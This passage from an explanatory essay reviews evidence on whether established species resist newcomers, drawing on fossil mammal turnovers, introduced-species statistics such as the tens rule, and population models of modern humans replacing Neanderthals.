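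An asteroid impact 66 million years ago killed all the dinosaurs except birds. Within a million years, some mammals were larger than any that had lived beside the dinosaurs, and mammals later became most of the large herbivores and predators on land. Mammals had warm blood, fur and milk, the traits often credited for their success, long before the impact. This timing is strong evidence that established dinosaurs had kept them out of the roles of large animals.

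The impact is still a single event, and it changed much more than the number of dinosaurs, since it also devastated plants and killed many mammals. The mammals that took over descended from those that survived this sudden catastrophe, probably helped by small size and a flexible diet. Neither trait would have made them better than dinosaurs at living as large animals.

Survival rates alone can also make incumbency seem stronger than it is. Older genera of marine animals are more likely to survive extinction events than younger ones. *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation than a benefit from being established, which is that vulnerable genera die out early, leaving mostly those that were robust from the start.

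### The exchange of mammals between the Americas

North and South America had largely separate mammals until a land bridge formed at Panama, usually dated to about 3 million years ago. A few animals had crossed the sea before then. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, collected 325 published records of crossings by animals, plants and other organisms. The earliest recorded crossings were about 23 million years ago, and crossings became more frequent as the climate cooled.

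More than half of South America's present mammal genera descend from northern immigrants, while only 10% of North America's have southern ancestors, according to *In the Wake of Invasion*. The usual explanation was that northern mammals were better competitors.

*Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry* (Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) tested three other explanations with nearly 20,000 fossil records. Northern mammals might have crossed more often, they might have formed more new genera after they arrived, or southern mammals might have died out faster, leaving fewer to go north.

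During the main exchange, in the past 2.6 million years, the crossing rates were nearly the same, at 0.65 per genus per million years southward and 0.60 northward. Extinction rates differed much more between the continents. Between the late Miocene, which ended 5.3 million years ago, and the Pliocene that followed, the number of native genera fell by 52% in South America and 25% in North America. The Pliocene extinction rate for natives was 0.32 per genus per million years in the south and 0.18 in the north. By the time of the main exchange, South America had only half as many native genera as North America. If each genus is equally likely to cross, a continent with twice as many genera sends out twice as many immigrants.

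This explains much of the asymmetry, but the timing makes it unlikely that northern immigrants were the main cause of the southern extinctions. The natives' extinction rate was already twice as high in the south as in the north during the late Miocene (0.17 against 0.08), when few immigrants had arrived. The two continents also had similar numbers of immigrant genera until the end of the Pliocene. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that a cooler, drier climate and a meteorite impact contributed. In the Pampas of Argentina, 37% of genera and 53% of species died out about 3.3 million years ago, just after the impact.

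Northern predators may still have mattered. Native southern hoofed mammals had never lived with placental carnivores, the group that includes cats and dogs, so they may have been easier prey than hoofed mammals from the north. Carnivores and even-toed hoofed mammals, such as deer and llamas, were the two northern groups with more immigrants in the south than expected by chance.

The study is less conclusive about how well immigrants did after arriving. In the Pliocene, their estimated origination rate was 0.65 in South America and 0.30 in North America. The uncertainty ranges (0.23 to 1.12 and 0 to 0.72) overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. South American fossils come mostly from the temperate south, and one Argentine rock formation provides about half of the native genera known from the late Miocene. The model corrects for uneven sampling, but it cannot reconstruct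 what happened in the tropics.

The best-known supposed contest was between two sabre-toothed predators: South America's *Thylacosmilus*, a relative of marsupials, and *Smilodon*, a cat that came from the north. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, compared the climates in which their fossils occur. On a scale from 0 to 1, the climates of *Thylacosmilus* overlapped by 0.34 with those of one *Smilodon* species and by 0.10 with those of another. The first species probably never met *Thylacosmilus*, which lived in Argentina, where that cat has no fossil record. The comparison used only 12 fossils of *Thylacosmilus* and 16 of the cats, so it is weak evidence against competition. A better reason to doubt competition is that the marsupial relatives' extinction rate had been high since about 16 million years ago, well before placental carnivores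 arrived.

### What fossils cannot resolve

All of these studies could miss small advantages. The estimate of 0.32 for extinction in Pliocene South America has a range of 0.24 to 0.40, or 25% either way, so nobody could detect whether competitors had raised the true rate by 3%. Most of the studies also count genera, and a group can lose most of its individuals or territory without losing a genus.

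Fast takeovers are just as hard to detect. At a constant advantage of 1%, a type that breeds once a year goes from 1% of a population to 99% in less than 1,000 years. Guo and colleagues kept fossils in their longest dataset whose dates were uncertain by up to 10 million years, and sometimes more. With dates that rough, a newcomer that eliminated a resident in a few centuries can look the same as one that arrived a million years after the resident had died out.

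A small, constant advantage between individuals does not explain a replacement slow enough for fossils to record. If animals that breed once a year took 10 million years to go from 1% to 99% of a population, their advantage would have been about one in a million per generation. Ordinary changes in weather, food or disease would overwhelm an advantage that small. When one group replaces another over tens of millions of years, it is more likely because the replacing group forms new species faster, loses fewer species, or survives occasional catastrophes better.

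## Records of introduced species

Fossils seldom show how often newcomers fail, because a species that arrives and soon dies out rarely leaves a trace. The best substitute is the record of species that people have introduced to places the species could not have reached on their own. Many of these introductions have dates, and a few lists include the ones that failed.

Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Biological invasions*, merged seven databases and counted 37,591 species that have formed self-sustaining populations outside their native range. The counts cover 264 countries, islands and other regions, and the average species is established in fewer than five of them. Plants are the largest group, with between 13,000 and 18,500 species depending on the database, followed by insects with about 6,800. The lists include only 38 bacteria and protozoa, mainly because few people have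 looked for them. New species are turning up at a rising rate in every major group except mammals, whose rate peaked around 1950.

### From arrival to harm

An introduced species must go through several steps before it has much effect on the resident species. People bring it to a new region (introduction), it forms a population that lasts without their help (establishment), and it expands beyond the places where it started (spread). Only some species that spread do noticeable harm, and a species can do harm without taking over.

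The best-known estimate of the odds is the tens rule. The British ecologist Mark Williamson and his colleagues estimated that about one in ten species imported to Britain established itself and about one in ten of those became a pest, or about 1% of all imported species. According to *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, they recognised an exception for organisms released to control weeds, which had a 61% chance of establishment and a 32% chance of controlling the weed, partly because people released so many of them.

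Later tests of the rule are hard to compare because ecologists disagree about what "invasive" means. Musseau, Bernard-Verdier and colleagues (2024), in *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science*, explain that some definitions require only that a species spreads, while others also require that it threatens native species. The animal studies below mostly concern spread, and the plant studies concern harm.

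### How often introduced species succeed

Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, tested the tens rule on all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. About half the species that people took across the Atlantic established themselves, and about half of those spread, so an introduced vertebrate had roughly a 25% chance of becoming invasive. People had introduced only about 5% of the native species in either direction, so about one native species in 80 became invasive on the other continent.

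They also tested the old idea that European species are exceptionally good invaders. A larger proportion of European species had been introduced to North America than of North American species to Europe, but once introduced, species from the two continents did about equally well. The imbalance came from the number of introductions, much as a larger pool of northern genera explains much of the mammal exchange between the Americas.

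*Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke 2008) also found high success rates worldwide. On average, 79% of introduced mammals established themselves, and 63% of those became invasive. The figures for birds were 50% and 34%.

*Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) used a database of 9,501 established plant species and 2,924 invasive ones. The two groups seem to be separate, because a summary from the researchers' own climate science centre, NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), gives the total as more than 12,000. If so, about 24% of the species have become invasive somewhere. If the 9,501 included the invasive species, the figure would be 31%.

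The rate in any one place is usually lower, because a plant that does harm in only one place still counts as invasive somewhere. It averages 17% for countries and 25% for continents. Among well-sampled environments it ranges from 7.2% to 33.8%, with higher rates on islands and in the tropics. For mammals and birds, however, Jeschke found no relationship between success and the size of the island or continent, so islands may not be especially vulnerable to every kind of introduced species.

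Few studies include plants that people grew but that never escaped. *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders* (Schmidt and Drake, 2011) includes them, using a list of 7,866 ornamental species that gardeners have grown in Hawaii since 1840. Only 5.3% had established wild populations by 1999, 1.8% counted as weeds and 0.5% were on the state's list of noxious plants.

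| Introduced species | Established | Invasive, among the established | Invasive, among all introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Vertebrates between Europe and North America (Jeschke and Strayer) | about 50% | about 50% | about 25% |
| Mammals worldwide (Jeschke) | 79% | 63% | 50% |
| Birds worldwide (Jeschke) | 50% | 34% | 17% |
| Plants in an average country (Pfadenhauer and Bradley) | not counted | 17% | not counted |
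| Ornamental plants in Hawaii, counting weeds as invasive (Schmidt and Drake) | 5.3% | 34% | 1.8% |
| The same, for species introduced more than 80 years earlier | 31% | 36% | 11% |

The last two rows differ so much partly because plants often take decades to escape from gardens. Schmidt and Drake think the 31% may show where the process levels off, but it is probably too high. Fewer than half the species have a recorded date, and about 11% of those had established themselves, compared with about 1% of the undated species (calculated by subtracting the dated species from the totals). Botanists may have been more likely to collect, and so to date, a plant that was already spreading.

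A species that has become invasive is still far from taking over. *A nature-positive future with biological invasions* (McGeoch, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes global data on more than 23,000 introduced species of environmental concern. The data include a separate record for each species in each country, and only 16% of these records report an ecological impact. Some of the other 84% may still be harmful, because many of these populations have not been studied closely. But McGeoch and colleagues think that harmless populations of an invasive species usually outnumber the harmful ones.

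### Numbers, enemies and disturbance

Musseau and colleagues list 39 major hypotheses in invasion biology, 34 of which concern what makes introduced species succeed. Propagule pressure, meaning how many individuals people introduce and how often, has the broadest support, and it has little to do with a species' ability. Jeschke and Strayer (2006), in *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America*, wrote that ecologists knew of no other factor that was generally strong.

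*Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies of how the number of individuals introduced affects whether a species establishes. In the 11 experiments that provided raw data, introducing ten times as many individuals multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11 (with a plausible range of 7 to 18.5). If ten founders had a 20% chance of establishing (odds of 1 to 4), a hundred would have a chance of roughly 74% (odds of about 11 to 4). The number of founders mattered most between 10 and 100, a range that also seems critical for bird introductions around the world.

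Luck alone could produce an increase this large. If each founder had an independent chance of starting a lasting population, as under the 2s rule, the chance in this example would rise from 20% to 89%. An Allee effect, in which founders need company to succeed, would make the rise even steeper. The average therefore shows no sign of a general Allee effect, although it could hide one in particular species.

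Outside experiments, people may release more individuals of the species they expect to do well, which would exaggerate the effect of the number released. Some critics suspected that the whole pattern came from a few datasets, especially records of birds that settlers' societies released in New Zealand. The experiments largely answer this objection, because researchers chose how many individuals to release. Cassey and colleagues also found no clear difference between experimental and observational studies, or between local and global ones. The effect was smaller in analyses that included other factors, so the number released may partly reflect traits such as how many young a species has each year.

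According to the enemy release hypothesis, an introduced species does well because it has left behind the insects, parasites and diseases that attack it at home, while resident species still suffer from theirs. For example, prickly pears, which are American cacti, covered about 24 million hectares of Australia by the 1920s. In 1926 Australians released an Argentine moth whose caterpillars eat the plant, and within about seven years it had destroyed most of the dense stands. The cactus, the soil and the competing plants were much the same as before, so the absence of an enemy must have been essential to the takeover. However, only 32% of attempts to control a weed this way succeed. Some weeds may not depend on enemy release, and in other cases the imported enemy may not do enough damage.

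An introduced species' traits also affect its success, though often less than you would expect. *Why are non-native plants successful?* (Blumenthal, Diez and colleagues, 2025) compared native and introduced plants in 69,441 plots across the United States. In about 80% of the plots where both grew, the introduced plants had leaves better suited to fast growth. Yet they were more abundant than native plants only in the deserts and the Great Plains. They were about equally abundant in northwestern forests and less abundant in northern and eastern ones.

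These patterns remained when the researchers compared native and introduced plants with the same leaf nitrogen, one measure of fast growth. Being introduced therefore seems to help plants in deserts and plains for some reason other than leaf nitrogen. Enemy release is one possible explanation, but it would also need to explain why introduced plants did worse than natives in two kinds of forest. The plots were also not a random sample, and some surveys favoured places with little human disturbance, where introduced plants may be scarcer.

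Compared with similar natives, introduced plants often did best where the surrounding plants were also fast-growing. Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that these places had been recently disturbed or were rich in nutrients. Ploughing a field or clearing a forest removes the established plants, so a newcomer that arrives quickly can take hold even if it could not displace a healthy resident.

Data on the garden plants in Hawaii suggest that traits matter more at the later steps. Schmidt and Drake tested how often a model could tell which of two species had succeeded, where guessing would be right half the time. In predicting which plants established themselves, a model using only time since introduction was right 82% of the time, and one using two biological traits (seed weight and chromosome number compared with close relatives) was right 76% of the time. In predicting which plants became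 noxious, the scores were reversed.

### A snake among birds that had never met one

Sometimes an introduced species has an ability that native species have no defence against. The fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which infects amphibians' skin, probably came from Asia and has caused amphibian declines in much of the world. The best-documented example among animals is the brown tree snake on the western Pacific island of Guam.

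The brown tree snake is native to Australia, New Guinea and nearby islands, where it lives alongside many kinds of birds. It reached Guam soon after the Second World War, probably as a stowaway in military cargo. Genetic evidence suggests that only a few snakes founded the population, so the species succeeded despite low propagule pressure.

Guam's forest birds had evolved without tree-climbing snakes. The brown tree snake hunts at night and climbs well enough to reach nests and sleeping birds. The island's only other snake is a small, worm-like species that eats ants and termites. Birds disappeared from the south first, and the losses moved north as the brown tree snakes spread. Ten of the 12 native forest species vanished from the wild on Guam, including a flycatcher that lived nowhere else.

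In the 1980s the ecologist Julie Savidge found that the spread of the snakes matched the disappearance of the birds. She found little support for pesticides or disease, which many people had blamed at first. When she put out live quail as bait, snakes took far more of them where wild birds had declined than where they had not. This is better evidence than we have for most takeovers, because the bait experiment measured the snakes' effect directly instead of inferring it from the birds' decline.

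A predator that eats most of its prey usually becomes scarce, which gives the surviving prey a chance to recover. On Guam the snakes could live on small lizards, some of them also introduced, so they stayed numerous while they ate the last birds. At their peak, the snakes reached perhaps 100 per hectare in some places.

The snakes came to determine which animals could live in the forest, but they did not take over most of the resources the birds had used. The birds had eaten fruit, seeds, insects and spiders, none of which is an important food for adult snakes. Spiders became far more common on Guam than on neighbouring islands that still had birds. A newcomer can therefore eliminate residents without taking over their resources, a case the competition models do not cover.

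### Newcomers that residents held back or outlasted

Introduced plants and animals often meet residents that are better competitors. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* (Johnson and Williams, 2020) examines two small annual plants in western Canada: corn salad, which had arrived from Eurasia by the 1880s, and its native relative, sea blush. Both are common in the same meadows, but they rarely grow side by side.

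To find out why, the researchers grew each plant in pots with up to 20 neighbours of its own or the other species, in wetter and drier soil. In the drier soil, a corn salad plant without neighbours would produce about 650 seeds, compared with 366 for sea blush, but corn salad suffered much more from crowding. The fitness ratio, κ, was 0.83 in dry soil and 0.60 in wet soil, which means sea blush was the better competitor in both. Niche overlap, ρ, was 0.85 in dry soil and 0.81 in wet soil. Corn salad can invade only if κ is greater than ρ, so the model predicts that sea blush will exclude it wherever they compete directly.

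In dry soil, a few corn salad plants in a stand of sea blush would leave a predicted 0.99 times as many plants the next year, which is within the margin of error of holding steady. In wet soil the figure is 0.74. Corn salad may survive in these meadows by growing in the driest or shallowest patches and spreading seeds from there. Its advantage is offset, but so is much of the native sea blush's, because tall introduced grasses dominate the same habitat. Native plants now typically make up less than 10% of the plant cover there.

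The Argentine ant's success varies greatly from place to place. In its native range in South America, it lives beside many other kinds of ants, and its colonies fight their neighbours. In parts of California and southern Europe, ants from nests hundreds of kilometres apart accept one another as nestmates, so they lose few workers to fights with their own kind and can overwhelm other species by numbers. They have displaced most native ants in parts of coastal California, but dry soil often confines them to areas near streams and irrigation. McGeoch and colleagues report the same unevenness worldwide, with strong effects on some groups of animals in some places and little or no effect elsewhere.

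The ant's success does not always last. Researchers in New Zealand revisited sites that Argentine ants had invaded and found that the species had disappeared from about 40% of them. The average population survived for about 14 years, and the resident ants partly or fully recovered afterwards. Canadian waterweed had a similar history in Britain. It arrived by the 1840s, choked many canals and rivers over the next few decades, and then declined to modest numbers in most places, for reasons that remain uncertain.

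Anyone surveying these invasions at their height would probably have mistaken them for takeovers. People also watch an invader most closely while it is causing trouble, so a well-known crash at a few sites can make a species seem to be dying out when it is still spreading elsewhere.

### The failures nobody recorded

Recorded success rates for introduced species depend heavily on who kept the records. A few birds that escape from a ship and die within a week seldom appear in any list. If a database has 50 successes and 50 failures, but another 400 failures went unrecorded, the true success rate is 10% instead of 50%.

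Jeschke told the Cary Institute, an ecological research centre, that introduced animals seem to succeed much more often than introduced plants. Missing failures in the animal records may explain part of this gap. A Hawaiian garden plant counts as introduced as soon as someone grows it, even if it never produces a seed outdoors. A bird usually counts only when someone releases it or it escapes, so parrots that never left their cages are unlikely to appear in a list of bird introductions.

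People also chose many of the species they moved. In the 19th century, Europeans abroad founded acclimatisation societies that released familiar birds and mammals to make the landscape look more like home. Jeschke and Strayer note that pets, farm animals and species that live around people do especially well as invaders. People carry them in large numbers and have often already created the farms and towns that suit them. The 25% figure for vertebrates is therefore a poor guide to how a species chosen at random would do.

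Some biases make success look rarer than it is. Recent arrivals count as failures even if they will spread later, and the average delay before a plant escapes may be well over a century in parts of Germany and Australia. *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* attributes the tens rule partly to such differences in timing. In Australia, 2,739 of 26,242 introduced plant species, or about 10%, counted as invasive, whereas the tens rule predicts 1%. Botanists expected another 5,907 to become weeds eventually, which would raise the share to a third.

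## Archaeology and ancient DNA on modern humans and Neanderthals

Modern humans entered Neanderthal territory several times before they replaced the Neanderthals, so the record includes both failed and successful invasions by almost the same newcomers against the same residents. It also includes DNA from both groups, which is missing for most replacements known from fossils.

### When the two met

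Stanford University (2019) puts the first encounters more than 130,000 years ago in the Levant, the land along the eastern Mediterranean. Early modern humans may have passed genes to Neanderthals even earlier, 250,000 to 200,000 years ago, according to genetic studies cited in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*.

The interbreeding that left Neanderthal DNA in living people came much later. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* (Shipton, 2026) dates it to between 51,000 and 44,000 years ago, based on the genomes of early modern humans in Europe. Each generation cuts inherited Neanderthal DNA into shorter pieces, so the length of the pieces in a skeleton of known age shows roughly how many generations had passed since the interbreeding. The interbreeding probably happened in the Levant, where Neanderthals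 were still living and where a modern human skull about 55,000 years old was found in Manot Cave.

The last Neanderthals probably died between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. Some sites in Spain and Portugal once seemed 10,000 years younger, but contamination with modern carbon probably made the samples look too recent. A claim that Neanderthals survived in the Urals until 34,000 to 31,000 years ago remains uncertain.

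These dates put the Neanderthals' disappearance 3,000 to 12,000 years after the interbreeding. Modern humans and Neanderthals may have overlapped in Europe for only 2,600 to 5,400 years, according to an estimate cited in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (Shultz, Montrey and Shultz, 2018).

### How large an advantage would have been enough

In 1989 the anthropologist Ezra Zubrow built a population model of modern humans and Neanderthals. Later writers usually cite it as showing that a 2% difference in mortality would have wiped out the Neanderthals in about 30 generations, or a thousand years. The 2% cannot be an advantage per generation, because that would change the ratio between the two groups by only 81% in 30 generations. At that rate, modern humans would have needed about 460 generations, or roughly 11,500 years, to go from 1% of the population to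 99%. If the figure means two extra deaths per hundred Neanderthals every year, the ratio would double every 35 years, and a thousand years would be enough. But that is a very large advantage, nearly doubling the ratio each generation.

Flores (1997), in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, gave both species the same birth rate, which falls as the land fills up, and gave modern humans slightly lower mortality. If Neanderthals die at a rate β and the modern human rate is lower by a fraction d, the ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans after t years is

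N/C = A × e^(−dβt),

where A is the ratio at the start. Flores took 1/(dβ) as the time to extinction. With lifetimes of 30 to 40 years and an extinction that lasted 5,000 to 10,000 years, d comes out between 0.3% and 0.8%.

This estimate is too low because 1/(dβ) is only the time it takes for the ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans to fall to 37% of its starting value. Going from 99 Neanderthals per modern human to 99 modern humans per Neanderthal takes 9.2 times as long, so the difference in mortality would have to be about 3% to 7% to fit the same dates.

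Nobody could detect a difference that small in the bones. Discover Magazine's *Short-Lived?* reports that old adults are about equally scarce among modern human and Neanderthal fossils, so any demographic advantage probably came from higher fertility or better survival of children.

A genetic estimate of modern humans' advantage is much larger. Neanderthals lived in small populations, where harmful mutations are more likely to accumulate, and Shultz and colleagues cite a simulation in which this left Neanderthals only 63% as fit as modern humans. If that were the only difference, modern humans could have gone from 1% of a mixed population to 99% in about 20 generations, or 500 years. The dates suggest that the replacement was slower, so either distance delayed it or Neanderthals had other advantages that partly offset these mutations.

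### Contests at a border

Shultz and colleagues modelled the replacement of Neanderthals by modern humans as a contest between bands of hunter-gatherers. The model starts with 100 bands in a line, 50 Neanderthal on one side and 50 modern human on the other. Bands die out at random, and a copy of a neighbouring band fills each empty place. Most deaths don't change the number of bands each species has, because both neighbours belong to the same species. At the border, the two species compete for the empty place, and modern humans win with probability w.

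The border therefore moves one step at a time in a random walk until one species has the whole line. With n bands on each side at the start, the probability that modern humans replace Neanderthals is

1 / (1 + ((1 − w)/w)ⁿ).

If modern humans have a 51% chance of winning each contest, (49/51)⁵⁰ is about 0.135, and the probability that they get 50 wins ahead before Neanderthals do is 1/1.135, or 88%. If they have a 52% chance, it is 98%. Neanderthals can win a few contests in a row by luck, but even a slight disadvantage makes it unlikely that they will win 50 more than they lose.

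The following figures come from the same model. The border moves about once in the average lifetime of a band, so dividing 10,000 years by the number of moves gives roughly how long the average band would have lasted if the replacement took that long.

| Odds in each contest | Chance of replacement, 10 bands a side | Chance of replacement, 50 bands a side | Average border moves, 50 a side | Average life of a band |
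|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 50% | 50% | 2,500 | 4 years |
| 51:49 | 60% | 88% | 1,900 | 5 years |
| 52:48 | 69% | 98% | 1,200 | 8 years |
| 55:45 | 88% | over 99.9% | 500 | 20 years |

A small advantage matters far more when there are many bands, because it adds up over more contests. With only ten bands on each side, odds of 51:49 in each contest give the favored side little better than an even chance of winning overall.

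Shultz and colleagues argue that replacement by pure chance would have been too slow. A band that lasts four years has no time to raise a generation of children. But by the same reasoning, replacement at odds of 51:49 or 52:48 would also have been too slow. The argument supports odds of about 55:45, meaning modern humans won 22% more contests than Neanderthals did.

### Replacement without an advantage

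*A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) assumes that neither species had an advantage over the other. In its main model, bands in Europe die out at random, and a copy of another randomly chosen band takes each vacant place. Occasionally, a band of modern humans arrives from Africa and has a chance to fill one of these places.

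If modern humans disappear from Europe, more arrive later, but nobody replaces the Neanderthals if they disappear. The Neanderthals are like a gambler with a fixed sum who keeps playing a fair game against someone with unlimited credit and must eventually go broke. Replacement is certain no matter how few migrants arrive or how many Neanderthals there are at the start, although it takes longer in a larger population.

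Shultz and colleagues object that one-way migration is itself an advantage, since it is hard to see why one species could settle in the other's territory but not the reverse. This objection is strong against the main model but weaker against a second version, in which Neanderthals can also move to Africa. In that version, if bands on both continents are equally likely to send out migrants, the odds of a modern human victory grow roughly with the square of the population ratio. If Africa has twice as many bands, the odds are nearly 4 to 1. This is because the larger population sends out more migrants, and each of its migrant bands has a better chance of taking over the smaller population it enters.

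This second version still depends on Africa having more people. A larger population might itself reflect an advantage, but it could also mean Africa had more habitable land. Kolodny and Feldman acknowledge that some archaeologists think much of Africa was thinly populated at the time.

They argue that selection has little effect when the advantage multiplied by the population size is about 1 or less. They do not claim that the two species were equally fit. In a population of 10,000, the threshold is an advantage of about 0.01%. Where only a few hundred people met, it could be close to 1%. A modest advantage on either side might therefore have made little difference, and Neanderthals would probably have lost to steady migration by modern humans even if they were somewhat fitter.

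The two research groups disagree about whether chance could have worked quickly enough, and much of the disagreement comes from how they arranged the bands. In the long line of 100 bands, each territory changes hands about 2,500 times before one species replaces the other by chance. Kolodny and Feldman also put 100 bands in a chain, but theirs was only ten steps long, and the median fell to 28 changes per territory. Over 12,000 years, that is one change every 430 years, which is plausible. With 500 bands in a chain of 50 steps, the median was 694 changes, or one every 17 years, which is faster than the rates they cite for traditional societies. So the length of the overlap cannot rule out chance unless archaeologists can also estimate how many bands there were and how they were spread out.

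### Could Neanderthals have died out by themselves?

Kolodny and Feldman still assume that the two species competed for the same places. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient* (2019) drops this assumption too. It models only the dangers of small populations, such as inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates and runs of bad luck, and concludes that these might have been enough to drive the Neanderthals extinct.

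*Living on the edge* (2019) also modelled Neanderthals alone, in three regional populations, using birth and death rates from modern hunter-gatherers and great apes. With no decline in fertility, the species had a 20% chance of dying out within 10,000 years. According to Popular Archaeology's *Declining fertility rates may explain Neanderthal extinction, suggests new model*, an 8% fall in fertility led to extinction within 4,000 years. When fertility was already lower, a fall of only 0.4% in infant survival could lead to extinction within 10,000 years.

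But the starting figure is hard to believe. A species with a 20% risk of extinction every 10,000 years would have less than one chance in a thousand of lasting 350,000 years, about as long as Neanderthals had Europe to themselves. Either real Neanderthal populations were more resilient than the simulated ones, or they were usually larger.

The timing is another problem for any explanation that leaves out modern humans. If Neanderthals were equally likely to die out at any time in 400,000 years, the chance that it would happen in a particular 10,000-year period is about 1 in 40. Small numbers probably made Neanderthals vulnerable, but the arrival of modern humans is the most obvious reason they disappeared when they did. Modern humans could have lowered Neanderthal fertility slightly just by taking some of the best hunting grounds.

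### The long stand-off in the Levant

Neanderthals and modern humans seem to have alternated in Israeli caves for more than 130,000 years. In *Interbreeding conditions for explaining Neandertal DNA in living humans*, Neves (2011) used this to limit how large an advantage modern humans could have had. He took a model he had built with Maurizio Serva, in which the two species were equally fit, and gave modern humans 1% to 20% more children. Assuming 20 years per generation, a 20% advantage eliminates Neanderthals in 600 to 1,000 years, and a 1% advantage does so in 11,000 to 20,000 years. Neves concluded that even 1% was too much, because the two species had alternated for far longer.

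His alternative has a similar problem. He ran the models with 1,000 people, and in a population that small, chance eliminates one of two equally fit and equally numerous groups after an average of about 28,000 years. For both groups to last 130,000 years with no advantage on either side, the Levant would have needed nearly 5,000 people.

The two species may also have competed less than the model assumes. If modern humans moved in during warm, wet periods and Neanderthals during cold ones, each could have had a considerable advantage in its own climate. The fact that they alternated in a region is therefore good evidence that neither was always better, but weak evidence that they were equal.

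Disease could also have kept modern humans and Neanderthals apart. Stanford University describes a model by Gili Greenbaum and colleagues in which each species carries diseases that the other has no resistance to. Groups that enter the other's territory fall ill, so the border hardly moves for tens of thousands of years. Interbreeding near the border slowly passes on genes for resistance. If modern humans brought more diseases from the tropics, they would have had fewer new ones to overcome, and they could have moved into Neanderthal territory while Neanderthals were still vulnerable to human diseases. In this model, which way the border moves depends on which side becomes resistant first, even if the two are otherwise evenly matched.

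### Replacement by merging

In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, neither species has an advantage. At regular intervals, a few modern humans join a Neanderthal tribe, take the places of an equal number of its members, and have children with the rest. If the newcomers make up a fraction χ of the tribe each time, the Neanderthal share of its genes after j arrivals is

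(1 − χ)ʲ.

With two newcomers in a tribe of 30 breeding adults, χ is 6.7%. The Neanderthal share halves after ten arrivals and falls to 0.5% after 77. At one arrival every 150 years, the fall to 0.5% takes about 11,500 years. Replacement within 10,000 to 30,000 years requires a χ between 0.8% and 8%, depending on how often newcomers arrive.

The model assumes that the supply of modern humans is unlimited and that nobody carries Neanderthal genes back into the modern human population. Its main problem is that it predicts the wrong ancestry for the last Neanderthals. If they had absorbed modern humans for thousands of years, their genomes should show it. But a Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia who lived about 40,000 years ago had only about 2% modern human ancestry, less than a Neanderthal from the Altai Mountains who lived about 80,000 years earlier. Other late Neanderthals in western Europe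 had been isolated for tens of thousands of years, even from other Neanderthals.

The paper acknowledges this mismatch and suggests that gene flow was uneven, so the Neanderthals with known genomes may come from isolated groups that the mixing never reached. That is possible, but then those groups must have died out for some other reason.

The Neanderthal DNA in living people shows that Neanderthal genes entered modern human groups, but the model depends on movement in the other direction, so this DNA is not much help in testing it. It does show that the two species partly merged. If everyone from both species had mixed freely, 2% Neanderthal ancestry would mean there had been 49 modern humans for every Neanderthal. The original Neanderthal share was probably higher, because selection later removed some of the DNA. Some useful Neanderthal genes, including several that affect immunity, spread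 among modern humans, who thus acquired some Neanderthal adaptations to Eurasia without having to evolve them.

### When numbers support culture and culture supports numbers

A group with more people can keep more skills alive, because somebody is always there to teach them, and better skills feed more people. If this feedback is strong enough, two equally able species can fare very differently. Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) describes an early model of this kind, in which modern humans prevail through a higher level of culture.

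In the latest version, *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (Kumata, Kadowaki and Wakano, 2026) gives both species the same birth rate, mobility and ability to learn. An area supports 20 people with simple skills or 50 with advanced ones, and a species acquires the advanced skills once its density passes 26. Only the ratios between these numbers matter. Each person crowds members of the other species half as much as members of their own.

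When both species have simple skills, they settle at about 13 people each. Neither comes near 26, so they can coexist indefinitely. But 50 skilled modern humans in an area crowd the Neanderthals there as much as 25 other Neanderthals would. The land supports only 20 people with simple skills, so the Neanderthals die out.

The model's result would be the same if the two groups' names were swapped. Modern humans win only because they start out dense and skilled in one part of the map, which makes this a case of bistability. The model does not explain how they got this head start.

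In a model by Kumata and colleagues, modern humans spread in two waves. Small numbers of them first move in among the Neanderthals and coexist with them. Dense, skilled populations follow, and the Neanderthals disappear. With values chosen for illustration, the first wave advances 0.96 kilometres a year and the second 0.20, so they would reach a point 3,000 kilometres away after about 3,100 and 14,700 years respectively. Modern humans and Neanderthals would then coexist there for more than 11,000 years, which is longer than most current estimates for Europe, though other values would shorten it.

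A narrow corridor can stop the second wave but not the first. People spread out when they leave the corridor, so their density falls. If it falls below the level that sustains advanced skills, the land supports fewer people and the advance ends. In the example, a corridor narrower than about 29 kilometres blocks the second wave. If the number of skilled people needed is only 8% higher, this width rises to about 80 kilometres.

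Kumata and colleagues suggest two places where this may have happened. Small, narrow stone blades spread from the Levant into the Sinai Peninsula but not into northeastern Africa. Similar blades are scarce in Iberia south of the Ebro, behind the mountains of northern Spain, though archaeologists dispute the dates there. The Sinai example is only indirect evidence about Neanderthals, because there were none in northeastern Africa to replace. Nobody knows the population density on either side of these boundaries. The model also assumes that nobody crosses them, but some people do cross real mountains and deserts.

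### Why the earlier migrations left so little trace

*Homo sapiens* lived in the Levant by about 120,000 years ago and had reached other parts of Eurasia well before 75,000 years ago. Yet people outside Africa today get almost all their ancestry from a migration within roughly the past 60,000 years.

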